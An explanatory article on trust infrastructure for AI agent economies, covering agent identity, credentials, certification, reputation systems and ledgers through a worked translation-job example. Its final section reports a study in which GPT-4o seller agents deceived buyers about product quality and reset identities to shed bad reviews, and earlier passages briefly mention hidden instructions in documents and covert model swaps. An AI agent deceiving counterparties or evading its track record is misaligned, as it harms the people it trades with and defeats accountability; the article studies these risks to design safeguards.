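# Trust infrastructure for agent economies: identity, credentials, reputation and ledgers

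## What agent markets need and what the DeepMind paper proposes

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or negotiating a price, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals have begun to deal with one another directly, which raises the old commercial problem of doing business with strangers. People use trade registers, licences, references, contracts and courts for this. The equivalent for agents is trust infrastructure, the technical systems and institutions that let one agent check whom another works for, what it can do and how it has behaved, and that give an injured party recourse. The usual components are identities, credentials, reputation, tamper-evident records and oversight.

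Suppose a company that makes coffee machines wants the manual for its next model translated into Japanese, and its agent finds a seller's agent that will do the job for $100. The two agents have never dealt with each other. Nobody at the company reads Japanese, and the manual describes a machine that competitors have not seen yet.

Before it hands over the manual, the buyer's agent needs to know who is behind the seller's agent, since an agent has no assets of its own to sue for. It also needs to know what the seller's agent can do, what its principal allows it to do, and how it has behaved on earlier jobs. Finally, it needs to know what happens if the seller cheats by delivering gibberish or passing the manual to a competitor.

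### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. It classifies these economies along two dimensions. The first is origin. An economy is intentional if someone builds it on purpose, for instance to experiment safely, and spontaneous if it emerges because many people adopt agents. The second is permeability, which is how much the sandbox and the human economy outside it affect each other.

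The DeepMind paper predicts that, unless something changes, the agent economy will arise spontaneously and be highly permeable. "Sandbox" is a slightly odd word for this because, as the paper acknowledges, a fully permeable economy that nobody planned amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing one. The coffee-machine deal, which involved real dollars and a real company, is an example. The term is useful mainly as a reminder that an agent economy could instead be planned or less permeable.

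Sealing the sandbox is hard. A fully sealed one would be useless, because agents create value by affecting things outside it. No single actor controls how permeable the sandbox is, since that depends on the choices of many companies, users and governments. One partial remedy in the paper is a separate currency for agents, with humans supervising its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would not spread directly to the wider economy.

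The case for building safeguards in advance is that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for a human to supervise in real time. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading programs far simpler than today's agents. A market for translation jobs may not be as fast or tightly linked as financial markets, but human reviewers could still struggle to keep up. If a person needs two minutes to review a $100 deal, an agent that makes a thousand deals an hour would keep more than thirty reviewers busy. Most of the checking has to be automatic, and most of it has to happen before payment.

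### Signatures and hashes

Automatic checks of this kind use two cryptographic tools. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes a fixed-length string from data of any length. For SHA-256, a common hash function, that string is usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept a document's hash can later detect a change in the document.

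A digital signature links a message to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software typically hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key was used to sign exactly that message.

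Suppose the seller's agent signs an agreement to translate the manual into Japanese by Friday for $100. If the seller later insists that the deadline was Monday, the company can show the signed terms to an arbitrator, who needs only the seller's public key to verify the signature. This check does not establish whose key it is or whether the translation is good. A thief who copied the private key could also produce valid signatures.

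### The DeepMind proposal, question by question

The infrastructure that Tomašev and colleagues ask for maps fairly well onto the buyer's questions, though they do not present it that way.

- **Who is behind the seller?** Each agent would have a decentralized identifier (DID), an identifier that its holder controls and that leads to the public keys needed to check its signatures. For some purposes, such as handing out a basic income in an agent currency, the agent's controller would also supply proof of personhood, evidence that an account belongs to one unique human being.
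- **What can it do, and what may it do?** The seller's agent would show verifiable credentials, statements that an issuer has signed so that others can check their origin and integrity. A testing body might certify its Japanese, for example.
- **How has it behaved?** Reputation would take the form of a portfolio of such credentials, with a marketplace signing one for each job the seller completes.
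- **What happens if it cheats?** Regulators could impose sanctions and revoke credentials. Automated overseers would watch the market and freeze suspicious transactions, leaving the hardest cases to human experts, and a tamper-evident ledger would give investigators a record to work from.

The DeepMind paper also proposes protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The buyer's agent could prove that it has $100 to spend without disclosing its whole budget, which the seller's agent could otherwise use to raise the price.

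The paper's answer to the last question is its weakest, at least for the buyer. A freeze helps if the alarm comes before the payment clears, and revocation protects the next customer, but the paper does not describe how the coffee-machine company would get its $100 back. It also states that records and oversight leave the question of legal liability open, although it considers the question tractable with good records.

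*Virtual Agent Economies* is a conceptual proposal and reports no test of this infrastructure. It says theory alone is not enough and recommends supervised pilots on narrow tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's fleet of delivery vehicles.

### Driver training and traffic lights

Eight months earlier, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had approached the same problem by looking at single interactions. Most work on safe agents changes the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. The paper compares this to driver training and proposes an equivalent for agents of traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which make driving safer without changing the driver. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents deal with their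 surroundings.

The distinction matters in practice to the coffee-machine company, which can choose or adjust its own agent but cannot retrain the seller's. It can, however, refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn users about websites without an encrypted connection. If enough buyers do this, sellers have a reason to adopt the safeguards, so infrastructure can also change the agents themselves.

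Chan and colleagues group their proposals under three functions. Attribution links actions and information to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others, and response infrastructure detects and remedies harm. In the translation job, their nine components would work roughly as follows.

| Function | Component | In the $100 job |
|---|---|---|
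| Attribution | Identity binding | Links the seller's agent to a legal person, publicly or only for authorised parties |
| Attribution | Certification | Backs a claim about the agent, such as that it deletes confidential files after use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Distinguish this running copy of the agent from others and link to its certificates |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Give agents a separate entrance to the marketplace, which the operator can close during an attack |
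| Interaction | Oversight layers | Pause the purchase until a person or a trusted system approves it |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Gives both agents a common format for offers and terms |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Hold the $100 in escrow until the seller delivers |
| Response | Incident reporting | Lets the buyer's agent report a fake translation |
| Response | Rollbacks | Reverse the payment |

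Both papers cover identity, credentials and oversight, but they leave out different things. Chan and colleagues offer the buyer more help in a dispute, including escrow, incident reports and rollbacks. Their identity binding can also lead the buyer to a legal person it can take to court, whereas a DID lets it recognise the same key-holder next time. They mention reputation only in passing and do not include shared ledgers among their components. The DeepMind paper proposes both, along with market-wide mechanisms such as auctions, currencies and monitoring, because it also aims to address crashes and inequality that no pair of traders could prevent.

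The components on both lists differ in how many parties must adopt them before they are useful. Chan and colleagues note that an agent ID helps only if other parties recognise it, and a communication protocol only if both sides use it. They argue that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful immediately, even if few others have them. This seems right for oversight layers, since the company could start requiring approval for every payment above $50 tomorrow, whatever the seller does. It is less clear for rollbacks, because the company can restore its own files unaided but needs a bank or payment network to help reverse a payment. Chan and colleagues also expect some resistance to rollbacks, since merchants find it hard to plan around orders that customers may undo.

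The buyer's questions about identity and track record therefore depend most heavily on what other people do. A credential for good Japanese is useless unless a respected body issues it and the buyer's agent knows of that body. But once a standard is widely adopted, it is hard to abandon even if it is flawed. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between internet networks and lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, a verifiable version of the protocol has spread slowly.

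### What the DeepMind authors added later

Two later papers by overlapping teams at Google DeepMind fill some of these gaps. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task humans routinely do) will first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that pass work to one another. They propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

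The main change for the buyer is that no agent could trade until someone had verified its owner's legal identity and bound it to the agent's cryptographic identifier. Agents would also deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks, and would forfeit it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. This brings the proposal much closer to that of Chan and colleagues, but the identifiers now sit in a central market directory, whereas a DID in *Virtual Agent Economies* works without a central authority. Tomašev and colleagues concede that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, might capture such central systems.

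The second paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), covers the buyer's decision. It distinguishes four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. It recommends delegating only work whose result somebody can verify, and splitting up tasks that are too vague or too much work to check. The translation is a poor candidate for delegation because the company cannot judge the Japanese without outside help and cannot take back the manual once the seller has seen it.

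The delegation paper also gives the fullest account of what happens when a seller cheats. The seller puts a stake into escrow before starting. The job counts as done unless the buyer objects within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. When a job goes well, the buyer's agent signs a receipt that becomes part of the seller's record. A seller that passes the work to a third agent is still responsible to the buyer for the result.

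These procedures are also still proposals. *Distributional AGI Safety* says many of its measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for AI agents, describes the delegation paper as conceptual and says it leaves implementation open. Google DeepMind was still seeking researchers for the basic work in June 2026, when its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million, run with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

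Cost may be the harder obstacle to overcome for small jobs. In the delegation paper, Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor" below which an agent should skip the full procedure, because negotiating, contracting and verifying can cost more than a short, predictable and unimportant task is worth. They also worry that safety could become a luxury good, and want a minimum level of reliability for every user.

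Invented numbers can illustrate where the floor might lie for the $100 job. If one unknown seller in twenty takes the money and delivers nothing usable, the buyer loses $5 on average, so a check that costs more than $5 is not worth buying even if it catches every cheat. If a leak of the unreleased manual would cost the company $10,000 and one seller in a hundred would leak it, the expected loss rises by another $100. The company could then justify a far more expensive check, or pay more to a translator it already knows.

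## Identity and credentials: who an agent is and who answers for it

Software can finish most identity checks in a fraction of a second. Suppose the seller's agent sends a DID and a verifiable credential before it asks for the manual. In the credential, a marketplace attests that the holder of this DID has completed 200 translation jobs. In the standard vocabulary, which Tomašev and colleagues also use, the marketplace is the issuer, the seller's agent is the holder and the buyer's agent is the verifier.

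### Checking a stranger's credential

The buyer's agent would go through five steps.

1. It looks up the seller's DID and the marketplace's DID. Each leads to a DID document, a short machine-readable file that lists the holder's public keys and the addresses for contacting it. The buyer's agent now knows which keys go with which identifier, though not who stands behind either.
2. It checks the marketplace's signature on the credential. If the check succeeds, nobody has changed 200 jobs to 2,000 since the marketplace signed. The marketplace may still have miscounted or lied.
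3. It makes up a long random number and asks the seller's agent to sign it together with the buyer's own identifier. Anyone who has seen a credential can copy it, but only someone with the private key for the DID named in it can produce this signature. Because the number is new, an impostor cannot replay an old answer. Because the buyer's identifier is in the message, an impostor cannot pass the question to the real seller and relay the reply, which would carry the impostor's identifier.
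4. It checks the expiry date and the issuer's list of revoked credentials. This shows that the marketplace had not withdrawn the credential when it last updated the list.
5. It decides whether to trust the marketplace. No cryptography helps here. A cheat could set up a marketplace, give it a DID and have it certify 200 imaginary jobs, and the first four steps would all succeed. The buyer's agent needs a list of issuers that its principal, or somebody the principal trusts, has approved.

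A seller that passes all five can still deliver gibberish. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid DID, builds up a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model behind the agent with a malicious one. Every signature remains valid, because the keys belong to the operator and work with any model. The paper proposes adding a hash of the model to the agent's identity and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what that model should do. This might work for a marketplace that sees thousands of an agent's jobs, but a buyer with a single $100 job has too little behaviour to compare.

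### Disposable and lasting identifiers

There are many DID methods, which are sets of rules for creating and looking up identifiers. Tomašev and colleagues recommend two. One of them, did:key, computes the identifier from a public key, so the operator doesn't have to register it and a verifier can find the key without a network connection. They consider this ideal for agents that exist for only one task. The drawback is that the operator can't change the key without changing the identifier. If a thief copies the private key, the operator has to abandon the identifier and every credential that names it.

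One suggestion for lasting, high-value agents is did:ion, which anchors its records in the Bitcoin blockchain through a second layer of software. The operator can replace a key and keep the identifier. But the buyer's agent can look up the identifier only while somebody maintains the second layer and runs its servers. A seller that hopes to collect credentials for ten years should worry about that upkeep at least as much as about the cryptography.

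An operator can also generate a thousand did:key identifiers in moments, at almost no cost, so a DID alone doesn't show how many people or companies are behind a large group of agents. Public agent registries built on the ERC-8004 standard have the same weakness.

### Agent IDs, identity binding and certification

Discussions of agent identity often conflate three things that aviation treats separately. A tail number identifies one aircraft, a register links it to an owner, and an airworthiness certificate certifies its condition.

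*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) models agent IDs on aircraft tail numbers. Each ID contains a unique identifier for one instance and information about it, such as its certificates, its past incidents and any other agents it has created. The IDs identify instances because copies of the same system can behave differently. Two copies of the seller's agent may run the same model, but one may have read a customer's document with hidden instructions to forward every file to a stranger. A certificate for the model would cover both copies, but if the manual leaks, an investigator with the instance's ID can find the copy that handled it.

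Identity binding serves the same purpose for agents as a register does for aircraft. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues define it as verifying the identity of a legal person and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The bound person need not carry all the responsibility. Some may fall on an employee who uses the agent, a manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. An insurer could also be bound to the agent. Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as what data it collects, which tools it can access and how much autonomy it has.

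An agent can have any of these without the others. If an agent had an ID but no binding, the coffee-machine company could report exactly which instance cheated it but would have nobody to sue. A binding alone would let the company sue the seller, but the seller might not know which of its 500 running copies leaked the manual.

Existing identifiers do not reliably show which agent is acting or who answers for it. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so many agents in one data centre may share an address, and one agent may get a new address whenever its operator restarts it. A login token shows one service that a request comes from a particular account. According to the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, such tokens do not carry over from one service to another and usually identify a user or device, so ten instances working for the same customer look like one. Adding the AI system's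 name to the request does not help, because an attacker can copy the name. Many accounts also lead only to a pseudonym, and two agents meeting directly have no comparable login system, according to the 2025 paper.

The 2024 paper lists four conditions for relying on an agent ID: nobody has altered it in transit, the claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the author deserves trust. Encrypted connections and signatures can ensure the first two. The third fails if the seller gives every copy of an agent the same private key, since any copy can then pass for any other. The fourth raises the problem of the imaginary marketplace again. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, mainly where agents move money or contact people. For example, a payment service could slow down agents without an ID rather than block them.

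### What the agent may agree to

An agent can have a verified owner and still lack permission for what it is doing. The seller's agent might promise to keep the manual confidential although its principal never authorised it to do so. The seller, in turn, needs to know whether the buyer's agent is authorised to spend $100.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs a worldwide system of codes that identify companies and other organisations. The digital version of this system already lets a company issue credentials that prove who its officers are. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that does not represent the foundation's official position, proposes adding one more credential to this chain, the Agent Mandate Credential.

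In the working paper's example, a chief financial officer lets a treasury agent exchange currencies. The officer issues the agent a mandate specifying its permitted actions, transaction limit, approved counterparties and period of validity. To make a payment, the agent sends the payment provider an instruction and the full chain of credentials, from company to officer to agent. The provider verifies the chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and checks the payment against the limits. It does not share the account credentials with the agent, so the agent has no bank login to leak.

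In the translation job, a mandate might allow the seller's agent to accept contracts of up to $500, including confidentiality terms. The buyer could then show that a named officer of a named company had authorised the agent to accept those terms. GLEIF acknowledges that countries differ on whether a court would accept a general authorisation given weeks earlier as sufficient human consent.

Much of the scheme is unfinished. The credential still needs a data format, and payment providers need a standard interface for receiving the chain. GLEIF has also not decided whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent, which matters if the seller's agent hires a proofreader.

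Revocation can take effect late because verifiers store copies of revocation data to save time and money. If an officer cancels a mandate at 9:05 and the verifier refreshes its copy at 10:00, the agent can keep trading for 55 minutes. The working paper suggests setting the acceptable delay according to how fast the agent acts and whether anyone can undo its payments, and deciding who bears the losses during that delay.

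GLEIF expects a common identity standard for agents to take a long time, because an agent combines many pieces of software and keeps changing. It argues that, until then, it may be enough to know who controls an agent and what the agent is allowed to do. This seems right for a $100 job. The coffee-machine company mainly wants somebody it can hold to the contract, and would only care which instance handled the manual if there were a leak. But the scheme suits companies with finance departments better than it suits a freelance translator.

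The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on similar questions. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how organisations might identify agents and what metadata they need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Fisher (2026) opened a series of NIST posts on the subject in August with *Back to the Future*. NIST regards many of the difficulties as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Booth (2026) and three co-authors continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

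NIST's planned demonstration project covers less than an agent market needs. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project will focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. The coffee-machine company does not have that visibility or control when it deals with a stranger's agent.

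### Who gets to see the name

Once an agent is bound to a legal person, the parties must still decide who may learn that person's name. Commercial identity systems for agents overwhelmingly assume that no agent should be anonymous, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The simplest version shows the name to every counterparty. This helps a buyer who may need to sue, but showing the buyer's own name can reveal its plans. For example, a marketplace that sees a coffee-machine maker ordering Japanese manuals can guess where the company will launch its next product.

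Zero-knowledge proofs can limit what the other side learns to a single fact. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a simple example in the late 1980s, which proves that someone knows a private key. The toy version below keeps only remainders after dividing by 23, a prime number. Powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so only an exponent's remainder after dividing by 11 matters. The seller's private key is 7, and its public key is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23.

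1. The seller picks a random number, say 4, keeps it secret and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by its private key, adds its random number and gets 3 × 7 + 4 = 25, which leaves 3. It sends 3.
4. The buyer computes 2^3 = 8. It then multiplies the 16 from the first step by the public key raised to the challenge, 16 × 13^3 = 35,152, which also leaves 8. The numbers match, so the buyer accepts.

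In general, with private key x, random number r and challenge c, the two sides match because 2^(r + cx) = 2^r × (2^x)^c. Someone without the private key could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge is hopeless. The buyer learns nothing else about the key, because the secret random number masks it. In fact, anyone could forge a record of such a conversation by choosing the challenge and reply first, then working backwards to the opening number.

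More elaborate proofs can cover statements about credentials. The seller's agent could prove that an approved marketplace has certified at least 100 jobs for it, without revealing its DID or the exact number. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can make a fresh proof for each deal, so that observers cannot easily link its deals. Ordinary credentials often lack this protection. According to He and colleagues, European law forbids issuers to track how people use the EU's planned digital wallet without the users' authorisation, but credentials in the formats its current design uses carry the same issuer signature every time they are presented. An issuer that sees one of these presentations can recognise its signature and identify the user.

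A proof that some verified company stands behind the seller doesn't tell the buyer which company to make a claim against, so someone must be able to reveal the company's name later.

He et al. describe a national system in China that divides the power to trace an agent to a person between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, including a face scan, and gives the State Information Center a reference number in place of the name. The center links that number to the public keys of the person's agents and issues each agent a credential confirming that a verified principal stands behind it. Neither agency alone can identify the person behind an agent, because the ministry doesn't know which agents the person has and the center doesn't know the person's name. To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the center to hand over the number and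 then compel the ministry to turn the number into a name.

Under this "split-knowledge binding", a hacker who breaks into a marketplace finds no names, and a leak from only one of the agencies does not link any agent to a person. The scheme protects people much less against the state. He and colleagues emphasise that the separation is institutional and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, as China's authorities lawfully can. No technical barrier stops an improper request, and nobody tells the person concerned. Each agency may log its own half of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs. The paper concedes that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint those parties too.

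The system also has practical drawbacks for a cheated buyer. The coffee-machine company would have to start a legal process to learn the seller's name, which few companies would do over $100. The name might belong to a straw man, someone paid to pass the face scan once who can then bind any number of agents. Marketplaces cannot recognise a principal who comes back with a new agent, so they cannot enforce a ban. The State Information Center can cut off all of a principal's agents at once, but its rules allow this only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, and the paper leaves the right of appeal unsettled. Sub-agents may share their parent's key, so a signature may identify only the group. A buyer abroad would face another obstacle because countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities.

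He and colleagues describe a system that was still in internal testing, and they give no usage figures. They expected it to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. They are also insiders, since the first author runs a company that helped develop the system and holds shares in the venture operating it, and the others work for public bodies involved in it. Even so, their account of its weaknesses is unusually frank.

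If only the $100 were at stake, the coffee-machine company could reasonably deal with an anonymous seller, as long as an escrow service held the payment. But escrow cannot undo a leak of the unreleased manual, so before handing it over, the company should know whom it would sue, or at least be confident that a court would identify the seller.

### Certificates that attract the wrong sellers

Certification can cover what a seller's name does not show, such as whether its agent deletes confidential files after use, but it has a discouraging precedent on the web. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) used a database of website safety to compare sites with and without the seal, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission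 charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

Edelman argues that a lax certifier attracts untrustworthy applicants, because sites with something to hide have the most to gain from a seal. TRUSTe issued its seals without much verification.

The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 translation agents leak customers' files, and that a certifier accepts everyone who pays. Leaky agents have more need to reassure buyers, so 30 of the 50 buy a certificate, compared with 190 of the 950 honest ones. Then 30 of the 220 certified agents leak, or 14%, against 20 of the 780 uncertified ones, or less than 3%. A buyer who insists on a certificate is more likely to get a leaky agent than one who picks at random. Even if every honest applicant passes, the certifier must reject more than two thirds of the leaky applicants before certified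 agents are less likely to leak than uncertified ones.

The most reliable protection is therefore a test that bad agents fail. A certifier could pose as a customer, send the agent a document containing an invented detail and check whether that detail turns up elsewhere. The certifier would have to repeat the test whenever the operator changes the model, and GLEIF considers it an unsolved problem to prove that an agent is still running in its authorised configuration. It would also help if buyers or insurers paid for the tests, because a certifier that depends on sellers' fees loses income whenever it rejects an agent.

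Marketplaces could also make Edelman's comparison routine by publishing how often certified and uncertified agents cause incidents. The buyer's agent could then drop any certifier whose agents do no better than uncertified ones.

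## Reputation: when a track record keeps an agent honest

A certificate shows how an agent did in a test, while a track record shows how it treated earlier customers. Tomašev and colleagues propose a portfolio of credentials, in which the translation seller might hold 200 marketplace receipts, a language certificate from a testing body and an escrow service's statement that the seller has never lost a dispute.

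Many online marketplaces publish an average rating, which doesn't show who gave the ratings or how much money was at stake. A seller with 99 perfect ratings for $1 jobs looks the same as one with 99 perfect ratings for $1,000 jobs. Receipts that state the price of each job would show the difference.

A portfolio can be incomplete because the seller decides what to show. An agent that cheated ten customers can leave those jobs out, whereas a marketplace's average includes ratings from angry customers. A credential that states totals, such as "210 jobs, 10 disputes", is therefore more useful to the buyer than a set of good receipts.

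### Cheap names

Either kind of record belongs to an identifier. If a new identifier costs almost nothing, a seller with a bad record can return as a newcomer under a new one. This is called whitewashing. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed its consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Buyers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, so they have to be wary of both. Newcomers then have to accept worse terms, for instance by working for less, until they have a record. This deters cheating because a cheat faces those terms again after every fresh start, but honest newcomers face them too.

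When names are easy to create, one actor can also pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. The translation seller could invent 50 customers and have each of them praise its Japanese. A cheat can drop a bad history by whitewashing, then use a Sybil attack to fabricate a good one, and so avoid most of the dues imposed on newcomers.

### What cheating pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses in each period between working honestly and stealing once, then starting again with a damaged or new reputation. Customers entrust it with value *v* per period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar, and a cheat can steal a share *θ*. The market may also require the agent to stake a share *s* of the value and forfeit that stake if it cheats. Tying up the stake costs an honest agent *a* per staked dollar, and restarting after a theft costs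 *k*.

A cheat therefore gets θv − sv − k this period, and an honest agent gets fv − asv. The difference is the one-period gain from cheating:

[θ − f − s(1 − a)]v − k

This version leaves out what an honest agent spends on doing the work well, which would make cheating more attractive still.

To illustrate the formula with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the translation seller handles one $100 job per period, earns a $5 fee if it is honest and could steal $50. Staked money costs 2% per period and a restart costs $2. In the formula, θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, a = 0.02, v = $100 and k = $2.

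- With no stake, cheating gains the seller 0.45 × $100 − $2 = $43.
- With a 40% stake, the gain falls to $3.80.
- With a 46% stake, cheating loses about $2. The break-even stake is just under 44%.

The $43 doesn't account for lost future fees. Suppose a cheat earns nothing while it rebuilds its reputation, and a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today. If rebuilding takes three periods, the seller gives up fees worth 5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about $14, and still gains by cheating. Honesty pays if rebuilding takes at least 12 periods. At 20 periods, the lost fees are worth about $61.

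In this example, reputation keeps the seller honest only because a good name takes a long time to replace. If fake reviews cut that time from 20 periods to three, the same seller with the same fees has a reason to steal.

A better reputation can make an agent more dangerous, because customers trust it with more. Gatta and colleagues find that when reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if θ(1 − β) exceeds the fee f, where β is the discount factor. For the translation seller, whose fee is 5%, θ(1 − β) is 0.025 when β = 0.95, so a better reputation makes the seller safer. When β = 0.85, θ(1 − β) is 0.075, and a better reputation makes theft more tempting. An operator that plans to close soon would have a low β.

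### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. It defines three registries.

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that leads to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token, so it could presumably sell a good record to a stranger.
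- The Reputation Registry lets any account except the agent's owner or operator post a score, with two free-form labels for what it measures.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

The first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found no working Validation Registry on any of them.

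| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
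| Rated agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never received a file, and one stock description of a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. The small shares of agents with a service may also be overstated. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the count is based on what the files declare, so it would include a service that never answers. Registrations have still kept growing, and by October blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

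The reviews are no more informative. Xiong and colleagues looked for evidence attached to each one, and also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents make through x402, a web payment protocol. Only 6.2% had. A real customer who paid from a different account would fail this test, but this is unlikely to explain most of the other 93.8%.

The scores also lack a common scale. Reviewers use the same field for star ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, scores labelled "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers rate out of five and others out of 100.

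The registry's summary function takes a plain average of whatever scores the caller selects, and the contract accepts values as large as 10^38. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One more review with a score of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 would stop that attack, but a slightly more patient attacker could still raise an average by adding perfect scores. A seller with four reviews averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost about a cent on Base. The median agent in the data needed only one perfect score.

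### How many reviewers are fake?

A new blockchain account needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, so someone has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues trace each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and flag reviewers whose money leads back to the same account. This catches an operator who funds 50 fake customers from one account.

It could also flag 50 strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. The study excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but describes no similar exclusion for exchanges' ordinary accounts and gives no false-positive rate. A platform that gives new users starting money would also look suspicious, as would a rating service that openly runs many accounts.

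The results on BNB Smart Chain call for some caution. Only 76 accounts posted reviews there, so the 59.2% amounts to 45 reviewers. Where agents also had unflagged reviews, the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of nine points. Sellers praising themselves would not lower their own scores, although sellers attacking rivals might lower theirs.

The method also misses some fakes. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. This pattern is much stronger evidence of fabrication than a shared funder, but the funding rule skips accounts funded by a contract.

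The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers under suspicion. Even without them, there is a case against relying on the scores, because almost no review comes with evidence of a job and anyone can post a review for a few cents or less.

ERC-8004's designers expected outside services to rate the reviewers and calculate better scores than the raw average, which they never meant to serve as the trust signal. Their specification warns that averaging everybody's reviews invites Sybil attacks, and the summary function requires the caller to choose whose reviews to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the layer for rating reviewers does not exist yet. One project, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but only buyers who use Helixa benefit.

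The designers' defence is reasonable for a noticeboard, but it leaves the buyer with the hard part, which is deciding which reviewers to trust. The coffee-machine company's agent would need a list of trusted reviewers, just as it needs a list of approved issuers before it can rely on a credential.

### Would an AI seller cheat?

The model by Gatta and colleagues assumes a seller that calculates. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the sellers were instructed that profit was their sole objective. Selling a good product honestly brought a seller $4, while passing off a poor one as good brought $6.

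The researchers also asked the sellers hypothetical questions. When asked about a final round after which all reputations would disappear, every seller chose to deliver low quality. When the researchers offered a clean identity to a seller with many bad reviews, 63% of the answers were to accept it. These are stated intentions, and the questions were rather leading. Each had only two options, and the one about identity included a statement that the seller had already committed fraud.

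The sellers' actions were milder. They passed off poor products as good in 26% of the units they listed and reset their identities about 11 times in each run of 100 decisions.

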